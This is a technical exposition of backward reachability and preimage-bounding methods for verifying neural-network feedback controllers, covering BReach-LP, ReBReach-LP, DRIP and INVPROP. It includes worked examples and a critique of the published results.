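$$\overline u-\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\overline u-\underline u-\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi(x)-\underline u)\big)$$

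equals $\pi(x)$ between the limits and the nearer limit outside them.

As a single-neuron example, let $x_{t+1}=x_t+\pi(x_t)$ with $\pi(x)=\tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, let the admissible controls range from 0 to 1, and let the obstacle be the interval $[\tfrac12,1]$. Every state in $[-\tfrac12,1]$ has an admissible control that leads into the obstacle. But the network's control leaves negative states unchanged and multiplies positive ones by 1.5, so the backprojection set is only $[\tfrac13,\tfrac23]$.

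The set $\mathcal P_{-t}$ contains the states that reach the target after exactly $t$ steps. Ruling out a collision at any of the next nine steps requires showing that the starting states avoid all nine sets.

### A robot that can pass on either side

In *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, Rober, Everett and How (2022) studied a robot for which the usual forward analysis fails. The state is the robot's position in the plane, the control is its velocity, and each step lasts one second, so $x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t$. The obstacle is the square $[-1,1]^2$. The controller has two layers of ten ReLUs and was trained on 100,000 samples of a formula that moves the robot from left to right, steering it upwards if it is above the horizontal axis and downwards if below.

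When the robot starts in a small square to the left of the obstacle and above the axis, every trajectory passes over the obstacle, and the forward sets stay small enough to prove that the robot is safe. If the square is instead centred on the axis, some trajectories pass above the obstacle and others below. The forward method encloses all the possible positions at a given time in one box. A box is convex, so if it contains $(0,2)$ and $(0,-2)$ it also contains $(0,0)$, the centre of the obstacle. The analysis therefore reports a possible collision, although no trajectory hits the obstacle.

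Dividing the starting square into cells would help only if a dividing line exactly matched the boundary between "go up" and "go down", because any cell that straddles the boundary has the same problem as the whole square. Rober and colleagues used a 4 × 4 grid, which puts a line on the axis, but a trained network's boundary may not lie exactly there.

The failure comes from the convex enclosures, not from forward analysis itself. Because the network is continuous, the positions the robot can reach at a given time form a connected set, which has to bend around the obstacle. In the training formula, for instance, a robot exactly on the axis slows down and stops at $(-2,0)$. An exact method that lists polytopes could represent such a set for a small network, but a single box cannot.

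Backward analysis starts from the obstacle, so it never has to enclose both groups of trajectories. Because the controller steers away from the obstacle, few outside states lead into it, and the backward sets stay close to it. Rober and colleagues computed nine backward steps in 2.35 seconds, compared with 0.5 seconds for the forward analysis, and none of the sets touched the starting square. These sets can also be checked against any other starting region, whereas forward analysis must be rerun for each one.

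They then trained a faulty controller that steers towards the obstacle along the line $y=-x$. This time the fifth and sixth backward sets overlapped the starting region. An overlap alone doesn't prove a collision, because the sets are over-approximations, but the simulated robot did reach the obstacle after six seconds.

The proof for the working controller covers only the sampling times. A robot that is outside the square at two successive seconds could still cut across a corner in between, unless the engineer enlarges the target to allow for this.

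### BReach-LP

These results come from BReach-LP, a method named after linear programs, which minimise or maximise a linear function subject to linear inequalities. BReach-LP takes one step back in time as follows.

1. Put a box around the backreachable set. For each coordinate $x_k$, one linear program finds its smallest value and another its largest, subject to $Ax+Bu+c\in\mathcal X_T$, $u\in\mathcal U$ and $x\in\mathcal X$.
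2. Run CROWN over this box. It returns two linear functions with $\Phi x+\beta\le\pi(x)\le\Psi x+\alpha$ for every $x$ in the box.
3. Solve the linear programs again within the box, but replace $u\in\mathcal U$ by $\Phi x+\beta\le u\le\Psi x+\alpha$. The new limits form a smaller box $\overline{\mathcal P}_{-1}$.
4. Treat $\overline{\mathcal P}_{-1}$ as the target and repeat, to get $\overline{\mathcal P}_{-2}$ and so on.

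In the one-neuron loop, the first step gives $[-\tfrac12,1]$. The neuron is unstable there. Its upper line is $(2x+1)/3$, and $x$ is a valid lower line, so halving both gives

$$\tfrac12x\;\le\;u\;\le\;\tfrac13x+\tfrac16.$$

To reach the obstacle, $x+u$ must be between $\tfrac12$ and 1. Under these bounds, the largest control can bring $x+u$ up to $\tfrac12$ only if $x\ge\tfrac14$, and the smallest can keep it from exceeding 1 only if $x\le\tfrac23$. The resulting set, $[\tfrac14,\tfrac23]$, is 1.25 times as long as the true set, $[\tfrac13,\tfrac23]$, while the backreachable set is 4.5 times as long as the true set.

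The result always contains the true backprojection set. If $x\in\mathcal P_{-1}$, then the control $\pi(x)$ is admissible and leads to the target, so $x$ lies in the box from the first step. CROWN's bounds hold throughout that box, so $\pi(x)$ lies between them. The pair $(x,\pi(x))$ therefore satisfies every constraint of the second set of linear programs, and each coordinate of $x$ lies between the limits those programs return. The same argument applies to earlier steps, because a state that leads into $\mathcal P_{-1}$ also leads into the larger set $\overline{\mathcal P}_{-1}$.

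Letting the control bounds depend on $x$ can make the over-approximation much tighter. A cruder method would use CROWN only to find the network's lowest and highest outputs over the box, then allow every control in that range at every state. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* compares the two approaches for forward analysis of a simple system, the double integrator. After the last step, the crude method's excess area was 654,556 times the area of the tightest box around the simulated states. With state-dependent bounds it was 1,590 times, and dividing the starting set into 16 cells reduced it to 34 times.

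Dividing the region helps BReach-LP for the same reason: the network is closer to linear in a smaller cell. For example, cutting the box $[-\tfrac12,1]$ at zero makes the neuron stable in both halves. No state in the negative half reaches the obstacle, so the linear programs have no solution and the method drops that cell. The positive half gives exactly $[\tfrac13,\tfrac23]$.

For $n_x$ state variables, $N$ cells and $\tau$ time steps, the third step requires $2n_xN\tau$ linear programs. The robot example, with 16 cells and nine time steps, requires 576. The formula is linear in $n_x$, but $N$ grows exponentially with $n_x$ if the grid is uniform.

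### Why certain arrival is the wrong guarantee

The first two steps of BReach-LP come from *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, published a year earlier. In the third step, the 2021 method keeps a state only if every control between CROWN's bounds leads to the target, whereas BReach-LP keeps it if at least one does.

The network's real control lies between the bounds, so if every control between them reaches the target, the real one does too. The 2021 method therefore gives an under-approximation. In the one-neuron loop, the smallest control must bring the state to at least $\tfrac12$, which requires $x\ge\tfrac13$. The largest must keep it at or below 1, so $\tfrac43x+\tfrac16\le1$, or $x\le\tfrac58$. The guaranteed set is $[\tfrac13,\tfrac58]$.

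An under-approximation works for a goal but can miss states that lead into an obstacle. Here it misses $x=0.65$, which the network moves to 0.975, inside the obstacle.

Loose bounds enlarge an over-approximation but shrink an under-approximation, because the states reached under a wider range of controls are less likely to all fall inside the target. In the 2021 paper's double integrator test, the target covered positions from 2.5 to 3.0 and velocities from −0.25 to 0.25. With a 2 × 2 grid, some cells produced no guaranteed states. Finer grids, up to 16 × 16, filled in much of the missing region. To check the results, the researchers sampled states from the computed sets and simulated one step, and all of them landed in the target.

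### How errors build up over time

Each over-approximation becomes the target for the step before it, so its error carries over. In the one-neuron loop, the states that reach the obstacle in exactly two steps form the interval $[\tfrac29,\tfrac49]$, or about $[0.22,0.44]$. BReach-LP instead steps back from $[\tfrac14,\tfrac23]$. Even a perfect step would now give $[0.17,0.44]$, because it would include states that lead only into the surplus part between $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac13$. The relaxation adds further error. The backreachable box is now $[-\tfrac34,\tfrac23]$, and taking $x$ as the neuron's lower line again gives a final answer of about $[0.06,0.44]$. This step raises the volume ratio from 1.25 to 1.73.

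In more than one dimension, boxes add another error, which control engineers call the wrapping effect, even if the bounds on the network are perfect. Suppose each step back rotates the state by 45 degrees. An upright square with area 1 becomes a diamond, and the smallest upright box around the diamond has area 2. Rotating that box and enclosing it again gives area 4, although the true set after two steps is an upright square with area 1.

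ReBReach-LP reduces both errors with a second pass. First, it runs CROWN again, but over the box $\overline{\mathcal P}_t$ that BReach-LP found for each time $t$, and no longer over the larger backreachable box. Second, it puts the whole path to the target into each linear program. When it looks for the extreme values of $x_t$, it also requires

$$x_{i+1}=Ax_i+Bu_i+c,\qquad \Phi_ix_i+\beta_i\le u_i\le\Psi_ix_i+\alpha_i,\qquad x_{i+1}\in\overline{\mathcal P}_{i+1}$$

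for $i=t,\dots,-1$, with the obstacle itself as $\overline{\mathcal P}_0$. A state no longer qualifies just because it can enter the next box. The same path must be able to continue all the way to the obstacle.

In the one-neuron loop, this removes the entire two-step error. Both $[0.06,0.44]$ and $[\tfrac14,\tfrac23]$ contain only positive numbers, so the neuron is stable and CROWN's bounds are exact on both. The path constraints then require $2.25x$ to lie in $[\tfrac12,1]$, so $x$ lies in $[\tfrac29,\tfrac49]$.

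### Results on the double integrator and a quadrotor

The double integrator is a point that moves along a line. Its state consists of position and velocity, its control is acceleration, and with steps of one second its dynamics are

$$x_{t+1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}x_t+\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\1\end{pmatrix}u_t.$$

The controller in these experiments has two layers of five ReLUs each. It was trained on 2,420 decisions of a model predictive controller that planned ten steps ahead and kept the position within ±5 and the velocity and control within ±1.

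Rober and colleagues measured error as the excess area of the computed box divided by the area of the smallest box around the simulated backprojection set. BReach-LP took 1.35 seconds and had an error of 21.96 at the last time step, so its box was almost 23 times as large as necessary. ReBReach-LP reduced the error by 88 per cent, to 2.74, but took 3.38 seconds. Kotha and colleagues later used ReBReach-LP as a baseline for their own method.

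In the longer paper from the same year, Rober and colleagues added a compromise called HyBReach-LP. It includes the path constraints from the start, so it needs no second pass, but it still relaxes the network over the large backreachable box at each new step. In the one-neuron loop, it would give a lower limit of 0.13 after two steps, between BReach-LP's 0.06 and the exact 0.22. They also reduced the running time by setting up the linear programs more efficiently and skipping those that cannot change the answer.

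| Method | Error at the last step | Time with the earlier code | Time with the faster code |
|---|---|---|---|
| BReach-LP | 24.5 | 1.54 s | 0.86 s |
| HyBReach-LP | 4.68 | 2.24 s | 0.84 s |
| ReBReach-LP | 2.97 | 3.41 s | 1.43 s |

With the faster code, HyBReach-LP takes no longer than BReach-LP and has less than a fifth of its error, so there is little reason to keep using BReach-LP. ReBReach-LP is still the tightest of the three.

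The same paper replaces the uniform grid with guided partitioning. The algorithm simulates random states from the backreachable set and draws a box around those that reach the target. The final answer must contain this box, so cutting it into smaller cells gains nothing. The algorithm therefore keeps splitting the cell that extends farthest from the box, and drops cells in which the linear programs have no solution. On the double integrator, it took two seconds to produce a bound as tight as that of a uniform 100 × 100 grid, while the bound from a uniform 12 × 12 grid was still looser after five seconds.

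Some error remained even then, because the path constraints only require each state to lie in the box for its time step, and the true set usually does not fill that box. A path can therefore pass through parts of successive boxes outside the true sets and still satisfy every constraint.

Guided partitioning made a much larger difference for a quadrotor drone, modelled as three double integrators with six state variables in total. Its controller has two layers of 20 ReLUs. Proving the drone safe with a uniform grid required at least five divisions per variable, or 15,625 cells, and took 3,796 seconds. Solving the linear programs more efficiently cut this to 2,064 seconds, and skipping unnecessary ones cut it to 1,365. With guided partitioning into 750 cells, the proof took 28 seconds.

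The drone's obstacle is a box in all six variables, including velocities between −1 and 1. A drone that flies through the same place at a speed of 2 is outside this target set. The proof therefore rules out fast collisions only if the operating region already excludes such speeds.

### Refining the domain with DRIP

BReach-LP relaxes the network over a region, then shows that a smaller region is enough. *DRIP* (Domain Refinement Iteration with Polytopes; Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei, 2022) relaxes the network again over that smaller region, and repeats this several times before moving to the previous time step.

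Write $p(x)=Ax+B\pi(x)+c$ for one step of the whole loop, and let the target be the polytope $\{x:A_Tx\le b_T\}$. Suppose that a set $D$ is already known to contain $\mathcal P_{-1}$; at the start it is the backreachable box. CROWN, applied to the whole loop over $D$, finds a matrix $M$ and a vector $n$ with

$$Mx+n\;\le\;A_T\,p(x)\qquad\text{for all }x\in D.$$

The refined set $D'=\{x\in D: Mx+n\le b_T\}$ keeps every dangerous state. Any $x\in\mathcal P_{-1}$ lies in $D$ by assumption, and $A_Tp(x)\le b_T$ because its next state is in the target. Together these give $Mx+n\le b_T$, so $x\in D'$. Hence $\mathcal P_{-1}\subseteq D'\subseteq D$, and $D'$ can replace $D$ in the next round. Stopping after any round still gives a valid over-approximation.

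In the one-neuron loop, the first round over $[-\tfrac12,1]$ gives $[\tfrac14,\tfrac23]$, as before. The neuron is stable on this smaller interval, so the second round gives the exact set $[\tfrac13,\tfrac23]$ without partitioning.

The refined set is a polytope whose sides come directly from those of the target, so the method does not need to solve linear programs to fit a box around it. Refinement was less effective when Everett and colleagues kept the boxes and linear programs of BReach-LP. Five rounds gave a clear improvement, but further rounds gave no more. With polytopes, five rounds gave almost perfect bounds for the first three time steps of the double integrator and somewhat loose bounds for the last two.

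The last two steps were still loose because this version, called DRIP-HPoly, puts a box around the polytope each time it runs CROWN. As with the intervals of the 1990s, the box loses any relation between the variables. The full version of DRIP avoids this by writing each point of the polytope as a weighted average of its corners,

$$x=Vs,\qquad s\ge0,\quad \textstyle\sum_i s_i=1,$$

where the columns of $V$ are the corners. Multiplication by $V$ becomes an extra linear layer in front of the loop, and the weights $s$ become its input. Finding the minimum of a linear function is then easy, because it is the smallest of the function's coefficients on $s$. With this change the bounds for the last two steps became much tighter too.

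DRIP reduced BReach-LP's error at the last step by a factor of 371 in a similar time, about 0.3 seconds. The factor applies to the excess area, so a set with 38 times the true area would shrink to 1.1 times the true area. Everett and colleagues measure the excess against the area of the true backprojection set rather than the smallest box around it, so their errors aren't comparable with those in the table above. Their comparison also leaves out ReBReach-LP, which had already removed 88 per cent of BReach-LP's error by the earlier measure, so DRIP's improvement over the best earlier method is probably well below a factor of 371.

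DRIP also gave a stronger result for the ground robot. Everett and colleagues divided the obstacle into four cells, where the earlier experiments had used 16, and ran 15 rounds of refinement for a single time step. The resulting set $\mathcal P_{-1}$ lay entirely inside the obstacle $\mathcal X_T$, which proves safety for any number of steps. If a state reaches the obstacle in two steps, its next state lies in $\mathcal P_{-1}$ and so is in the obstacle. The original state is therefore also in $\mathcal P_{-1}$, and so already in the obstacle. Repeating the argument covers every longer path, so a robot that starts outside the obstacle is never inside it at a later sampling time. The nine backward sets in the earlier experiment proved this only for nine seconds.

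The polytopes can become complicated because each round adds an inequality for every side of the target, and each computed polytope becomes the target for the next time step back. In two dimensions with five rounds per step, the upper limit is 24 inequalities after one step, 124 after two and 15,624 after five. The number of corners can grow even faster. In six dimensions, it can be proportional to the cube of the number of inequalities, so DRIP-HPoly, which never lists the corners, is more practical. Everett and colleagues suggest occasionally replacing the polytope with a simpler one, but found this unnecessary for their two-dimensional systems.

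Further rounds never enlarge the set, but they may not shrink it. Each set is convex, so it always contains the convex hull of the backprojection set, and it may stop shrinking well before it reaches that hull. For example, if the next state is $|x|$ and the target is $[0,1]$, CROWN with equal lower slopes rules out nothing in $[-2,2]$, as the first section showed. Every later round then starts from $[-2,2]$, although the backprojection set is $[-1,1]$. Everett and colleagues left convergence to future work. In DRIP, the target can affect the intermediate bounds only by shrinking the domain between rounds.

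## Inverse bound propagation, 2023

In 2023, Kotha and colleagues introduced INVPROP, short for inverse propagation. When INVPROP bounds a neuron, it directly uses the constraint on the network's output, even though the output comes later in the network. DRIP had used this constraint indirectly, through the input region. INVPROP still uses CROWN's substitution from output to input, so it needs no linear programming solver and can run on a graphics processor.

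### One half-space at a time

Write the output set as $\{y : Hy+d\le 0\}$, with one row of $H$ and one entry of $d$ for each inequality. A rectangular obstacle in the plane has four sides, so $H$ has four rows. For a direction $c$ in the input space, INVPROP looks for

$$m(c)=\min\{\,c^\top x \;:\; x\in C,\;\; Hf(x)+d\le 0\,\}.$$

Every input in the preimage satisfies $c^\top x\ge m(c)$, so each direction $c$ gives a half-space that contains the whole preimage. The intersection of these half-spaces over all directions is the preimage's convex hull. With finitely many directions, the intersection is a polytope that contains the hull.

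A lower bound on $m(c)$ is enough, because replacing $m(c)$ with a smaller number moves the edge of the half-space outwards, and the half-space still contains the preimage. The task is to find a bound that is quick to compute and as close to $m(c)$ as possible. The first section described a slower method, which finds $m(c)$ through a series of verification checks that may each take exponential time.

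CROWN cannot solve this problem directly. It minimises a function of the outputs over a known set of inputs, whereas here the function depends on the inputs and the constraint is on the outputs. Kotha and colleagues convert this problem into the kind CROWN solves by writing it as an integer program, then as a linear program, and then taking the linear program's dual.

### From an integer program to a linear program

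The only difficulty in computing $m(c)$ exactly is the ReLUs. Take an unstable neuron with incoming value $z$ between $l$ and $u$, and let $\hat z$ be its output. A variable $s$ that can only be 0 or 1 records whether the neuron is active:

$$0\le\hat z\le us,\qquad z\le\hat z\le z-l(1-s),\qquad s\in\{0,1\}.$$

If $s=1$, the second pair of inequalities forces $\hat z=z$. If $s=0$, the first pair forces $\hat z=0$, and the second then requires $z\le 0$. The constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly. Together with the network's linear layers and the output constraint, they form a mixed-integer linear program whose minimum is $m(c)$. Solving this program is NP-hard in general. Kotha and colleagues regard Vincent and Schwager's marching algorithm as a specialised way to solve it for control problems.

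The standard remedy is to let $s$ take any value between 0 and 1. The two upper limits on $\hat z$ then pull in opposite directions as $s$ changes, since $us$ rises while $z-l(1-s)$ falls. They meet at $s=(z-l)/(u-l)$, where both equal $u(z-l)/(u-l)$. So the relaxed constraints amount to

$$\hat z\ge 0,\qquad \hat z\ge z,\qquad \hat z\le\frac{u(z-l)}{u-l},$$

which is a triangle with the upper line from the first section as its top side. The whole problem is now a linear program. Its minimum is at most $m(c)$, because the relaxation only adds possibilities.

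The same program can bound a hidden neuron if $z_j^{(i)}$, the value entering neuron $j$ of layer $i$, replaces $c^\top x$ as the quantity to minimise or maximise. Tighter bounds on the hidden neurons make all the triangles smaller. But each round of tightening requires solving two linear programs per neuron, each involving the entire network, and one round is not enough. Kotha and colleagues judged that this would take too much computation.

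### Moving the output constraint into the objective

INVPROP avoids the solver by using a Lagrange multiplier. Choose a vector $\gamma\ge 0$ with one entry per output inequality. If $x$ lies in the preimage, every entry of $Hf(x)+d$ is zero or negative, so adding $\gamma^\top(Hf(x)+d)$ to $c^\top x$ cannot increase it. Therefore

$$m(c)\;\ge\;\min_{x\in C}\;\big[\,c^\top x+\gamma^\top\big(Hf(x)+d\big)\big].$$

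The minimum on the right runs over all of $C$, with no constraint on the output, so inputs outside the preimage are allowed again. Each inequality they violate adds a penalty scaled by $\gamma$.

CROWN can handle this problem because it amounts to minimizing a function over a box of inputs. The function is the output of a slightly larger network, which combines the outputs of $f$ with weights $\gamma^\top H$ and adds $c^\top x$ through a connection that skips all the hidden layers. CROWN returns a number no larger than the true minimum, so every $\gamma\ge0$ and every choice of slopes $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower bound on $m(c)$. A poor choice makes the half-space looser but never excludes a dangerous input.

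With the best $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, the bound equals the minimum of the linear program. This follows from strong duality, the theorem that a feasible linear program with a finite minimum has the same optimal value as its dual. In principle, the bound is therefore just as tight without the solver, provided that the search finds the best $\alpha$ and $\gamma$.

### The backward recursion

To write the bound as a formula, first absorb the output constraint into the last layer by replacing $W^{(L)}$ with $HW^{(L)}$ and $b^{(L)}$ with $Hb^{(L)}+d$. The modified network's output $z^{(L)}$ is then $Hf(x)+d$, and the quantity to bound from below is $c^\top x+\gamma^\top z^{(L)}$. Let $\nu^{(i)}$ be minus the coefficients of $z^{(i)}$ in this expression at the point where the substitution reaches layer $i$. Write $[t]_+=\max(0,t)$ and $[t]_-=\max(0,-t)$. The recursion starts at the output and runs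 backwards:

$$\nu^{(L)}=-\gamma,\qquad \hat\nu^{(i)}=W^{(i+1)\top}\nu^{(i+1)},$$

$$\nu_j^{(i)}=\begin{cases}\hat\nu_j^{(i)} & \text{if neuron } j \text{ is always active,}\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if it is always inactive,}\\[2pt] \dfrac{u_j^{(i)}}{u_j^{(i)}-l_j^{(i)}}\,[\hat\nu_j^{(i)}]_+-\alpha_j^{(i)}[\hat\nu_j^{(i)}]_- & \text{if it is unstable.}\end{cases}$$

The last case is the rule from the first section with the sign reversed. When $\hat\nu_j$ is positive, the neuron's output has a negative coefficient, so a lower bound on the whole expression uses the upper line, with slope $u/(u-l)$. When $\hat\nu_j$ is negative, the bound uses the lower line, with slope $\alpha$.

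Once the recursion reaches the input, $x$ has the coefficient vector $r=c-W^{(1)\top}\nu^{(1)}$. The smallest value of $r^\top x$ over a box is easy to find, because each coordinate goes to its lower limit if its coefficient is positive and to its upper limit if negative. Adding the constants collected along the way gives

$$g_c(\alpha,\gamma)=\sum_k\Big([r_k]_+\,l_k^{(0)}-[r_k]_-\,u_k^{(0)}\Big)-\sum_{i=1}^{L}\nu^{(i)\top}b^{(i)}+\sum_{i=1}^{L-1}\sum_{j\text{ unstable}}\frac{u_j^{(i)}l_j^{(i)}}{u_j^{(i)}-l_j^{(i)}}[\hat\nu_j^{(i)}]_+ .$$

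Here $l^{(0)}$ and $u^{(0)}$ are the limits of the input box. The last sum is never positive, since $l<0<u$ for an unstable neuron, and it shrinks toward zero as the bounds get narrower.

The signs agree with Theorem 1 in the conference version by Kotha and colleagues, but that version prints the denominators with the layer and neuron indices swapped. The theorem also starts from $\nu^{(L)}=-\gamma$ but omits the modified last layer, which appears only in the proof. Applying the printed formula to the original weights therefore drops $H$ and $d$.

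Bounding a hidden neuron requires only one change to the recursion. A lower bound on $z_j^{(i)}$ comes from setting $c=0$ and subtracting 1 from $\nu_j^{(i)}$ when the recursion reaches that neuron. An upper bound comes from adding 1 instead and changing the sign of the result. If $\gamma=0$, every $\nu$ after layer $i$ is zero, so the substitution in effect starts at the neuron itself and INVPROP reduces to ordinary bound propagation with adjustable slopes. For a half-space in the input, $\gamma=0$ makes every $\nu$ zero, and the bound is the smallest value of $c^\top x$ over the box.

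The formula consists of matrix products and simple operations on each neuron, so standard deep learning software can compute its gradient with respect to $\alpha$ and $\gamma$. INVPROP improves both by gradient ascent. After each step, it moves any $\alpha$ outside $[0,1]$ and any negative $\gamma$ back to the nearest permitted value. The bound is valid whenever the search stops.

### The absolute-value network again

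Take $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ on $[-2,2]$ with the output constraint $y\le1$. The preimage is $[-1,1]$. To find its left end, minimise $x$, so that $c=1$, $H=1$ and $d=-1$. Use the lower line 0 for the first neuron and $-x$ for the second. Then $f(x)\ge-x$, and for any $\gamma\ge0$

$$x+\gamma\big(f(x)-1\big)\;\ge\;x+\gamma(-x-1)=(1-\gamma)x-\gamma .$$

For $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is smallest at $x=-2$, where it equals $-2+\gamma$. When $\gamma$ exceeds 1, the coefficient of $x$ is negative, so the minimum is at $x=2$ and equals $2-3\gamma$.

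| $\gamma$ | Lower bound on $x$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | −2 |
| 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 1 | −1 (exact) |
| 1.5 | −2.5 |

At $\gamma=1$ the penalty for a large output cancels the gain from moving left. By symmetry, maximising $x$ gives 1, so the two half-spaces together give the exact preimage. DRIP makes no progress on this problem if CROWN uses equal lower slopes, whereas INVPROP chooses separate slopes for each half-space.

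The best $\gamma$ depends on the slopes. If the slopes are equal, the lower bound on $f$ is 0 and the bound on $x$ becomes $-2-\gamma$, so any positive $\gamma$ loosens it. Kotha and colleagues start every $\alpha$ at 0.5 and every $\gamma$ at 0.025, which gives $-2.025$ here. Gradient ascent then reduces $\gamma$, while the slopes barely move because their gradient is proportional to $\gamma$. With the same step size for both, plain gradient ascent would push $\gamma$ to 0 and leave the bound at $-2$. The linear program does not have this problem, which arises because the formula multiplies $\alpha$ by $\gamma$. In practice, the dual bound may therefore be looser than the linear program's minimum.

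If the preimage is empty, the bound may increase without limit. For the constraint $y\ge3$, the penalty is $\gamma(3-f(x))$, and the upper lines give $f(x)\le2$, so the lower bound on $x$ is $-2+\gamma$. Once $\gamma$ exceeds 4, $x$ would have to be greater than 2, which is outside the domain, so no input can produce an output of 3 or more.

### Why the bounds need several rounds

In ordinary bound propagation, the bounds for a layer depend only on earlier layers, so one sweep from the first layer to the last is enough. With an output constraint, the bounds on layer 2, for example, also depend on how loosely the method relaxes layer 5, which in turn depends on the bounds on layer 2. Whatever order the method processes the layers in, it must compute some bounds before the bounds they depend on are final.

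INVPROP starts with bounds from a fast forward method, then repeatedly passes through the hidden layers from the last back toward the input. Within a layer, it tightens the upper and lower bounds of all neurons in parallel, and each bound has its own $\alpha$ and $\gamma$. It updates the half-spaces at the end of each round and stops when they no longer improve. The hidden bounds do not depend on the direction $c$, so all half-spaces share them, and adding a half-space takes little extra compute once the bounds are tight.

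Kotha and colleagues use a small example to show what the output constraint contributes. The network is

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1),\qquad x\in[-2,2],\qquad 1\le y\le1.02.$$

The value entering the first neuron is $x$ itself. The input region alone confines it to $[-2,2]$. The part of the network after this neuron implies only that it is at most 1.02, since the other ReLU cannot be negative. Together, the two constraints confine it to $[0,0.01]$, because a negative $x$ would make the output less than 1, and for positive $x$ the output is $2x+1$.

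The relaxed problem does not give this answer in the first round, when the upper lines are $x/2+1$ and $0.75x+1.5$. Their sum must be at least 1, so $x\ge-1.2$. The lower lines already give the exact upper limit of 0.01. These limits tighten the upper lines, and with the best $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ in each round, the limits change as follows.

| After round | Limits on $x$ | Length compared with the true interval |
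|---|---|---|
| 0 | $[-2,\ 2]$ | 400 |
| 1 | $[-1.2,\ 0.01]$ | 121 |
| 2 | $[-0.0137,\ 0.01]$ | 2.4 |
| 3 | $[-0.0041,\ 0.01]$ | 1.4 |
| 4 | $[-0.0017,\ 0.01]$ | 1.2 |

The second round helps most because the second neuron's lower limit is then almost zero, and after that round the neuron is stable.

Since both hidden values in this network are linear functions of $x$, DRIP could get the same benefit by shrinking the input region, but this does not work in the following deeper network. The first hidden layer computes $|x|$ on $[-2,2]$, the second contains one neuron with incoming value $v=|x|-1$, and the output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(v)$. Forward bounds put $v$ in $[-1,1]$. If the output must be at least $\tfrac12$, the preimage is $[-2,-1.5]\cup[1.5,2]$. Its convex hull is the whole domain, so a method that can only shrink a convex input region cannot tighten the bounds on $v$. INVPROP applies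 the constraint at the neuron, where the ReLU's upper relaxation line $(v+1)/2$ must be at least $\tfrac12$, so $v\ge0$ and the neuron is stable. In the next round the relaxation is exact and gives $v\ge\tfrac12$. The set of inputs is still $[-2,2]$ here, but in a network with more inputs the tighter bounds on $v$ could narrow the ranges of the other inputs.

### What the extra rounds cost

For a network with $L$ layers, each bound needs a pass from the output back through all $L$ layers. Every hidden layer needs such a pass, so the work per round grows with $L^2$. Kotha and colleagues name this as one of the method's limitations and contrast it with the linear growth in traditional forward verification.

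The linear figure applies to a verifier that takes the hidden bounds as given and repeats only the final pass. If CROWN computes each layer's bounds by substituting back to the input, its work also grows quadratically. With 20 hidden layers, that takes $1+2+\dots+20=210$ layer steps, compared with $20\times21=420$ for one round of INVPROP. Most of the extra computation then comes from the number of rounds and gradient steps. One way to reduce it is to apply the output constraint only to the last few layers, as Kotha and colleagues did when they used INVPROP to verify the robustness of larger networks.

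### Ten steps back from an obstacle

The first control experiment uses a double integrator with an obstacle at positions from 4.5 to 5.0 and velocities from −0.25 to 0.25. Kotha and colleagues turn one step of the closed-loop system into an ordinary ReLU network with layers of 12, 7 and 2 neurons. The state has to pass through the hidden layers alongside the controller's neurons, but a ReLU would set its negative values to zero. They subtract a known lower limit $M$ before the ReLU and add it back afterwards. Since $x-M$ is never negative, these neurons are stable and add no relaxation error.

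For several time steps, INVPROP stacks copies of this network and merges neighbouring linear layers, so ten steps give a network with 21 layers. Unlike BReach-LP and DRIP, it always uses the obstacle itself as the output constraint, so errors do not carry over from one target to the next. It also reuses hidden bounds from problems with fewer steps. A state that reaches the obstacle in ten steps moves to a state that reaches it in nine, so the bounds from the nine-step problem remain valid as long as the path stays in the operating region. Only the layers near the input need new bounds.

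The baseline was ReBReach-LP, the tightest of the linear programming methods from the previous section. The second experiment used a quadrotor with six state variables.

| System | Method | Partitions | Tightness | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | ReBReach-LP | yes | volume ratio 4,021 | 42.9 s |
| Double integrator | INVPROP | none | volume ratio 1.46 | 17.9 s |
| Quadrotor | ReBReach-LP | none | volume 64 | 11.8 s |
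| Quadrotor | ReBReach-LP | 15,625 | volume 0.064 | 662 s |
| Quadrotor | INVPROP | none | volume 0.0000249 | 214 s |

On the double integrator, INVPROP computed a set about 2,750 times smaller than the baseline's, and did so 2.4 times faster. Both methods ran on the same hardware, and Kotha and colleagues list only CPUs for the control experiments, so the speedup does not come from a GPU.

Part of the improvement could come from the shape of the sets. INVPROP used 40 half-planes, each rotated by 9 degrees from the last, while ReBReach-LP produces boxes. The shape matters for a double integrator because going back in time shears the set. If the controller applied no acceleration, the states that reach this obstacle after ten steps would form a slanted parallelogram with area 0.25, and the smallest box around it would have area 2.75.

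But shape cannot account for most of the gain. Kotha and colleagues also tracked the ten-step set over about 60 rounds of tightening, using the same 40 half-planes throughout. Before the tightening, INVPROP's set was at least as loose as the baseline's. Over those rounds, the volume ratio fell by four orders of magnitude, and the total width of the bounds in the second hidden layer fell by two.

The volume ratios are estimates from one million sampled inputs, but the set is proven to contain the preimage. If the same samples were used for both volumes, the baseline's ratio of 4,021 means that at most 248 samples fell inside the exact preimage. If they were also drawn at random, the standard error of INVPROP's ratio would be at least 0.05, which would make the second decimal of 1.46 unreliable but hardly affect the comparison with 4,021.

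The choice of baseline matters more. Kotha and colleagues left out DRIP because its implementation became numerically unstable over ten time steps. They say INVPROP also gave tighter bounds than DRIP in preliminary experiments, but they report no figures. The factor of 2,750 is therefore an improvement over ReBReach-LP, and the margin over DRIP is unknown.

### The quadrotor

The quadrotor's one-step network has four hidden layers of 26, 26, 9 and 9 neurons, including ReLUs that enforce the control limits. Kotha and colleagues used six half-spaces, two for each position coordinate, so the result is a box in physical space. The table gives each box's volume, not its ratio to the exact preimage's volume, so it doesn't show how close each box is to the smallest possible one.

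According to the paper's text, INVPROP is 257 times tighter and 3.29 times faster than the partitioned baseline, but the figures in its table give different ratios. The baseline's volume of 0.064 is about 2,570 times INVPROP's 0.0000249, and its running time of 662.2 seconds is 3.1 times INVPROP's 213.8. The first discrepancy looks like a misplaced decimal point, either in the stated factor or in one of the volumes. INVPROP's box is much smaller whichever figure is correct.

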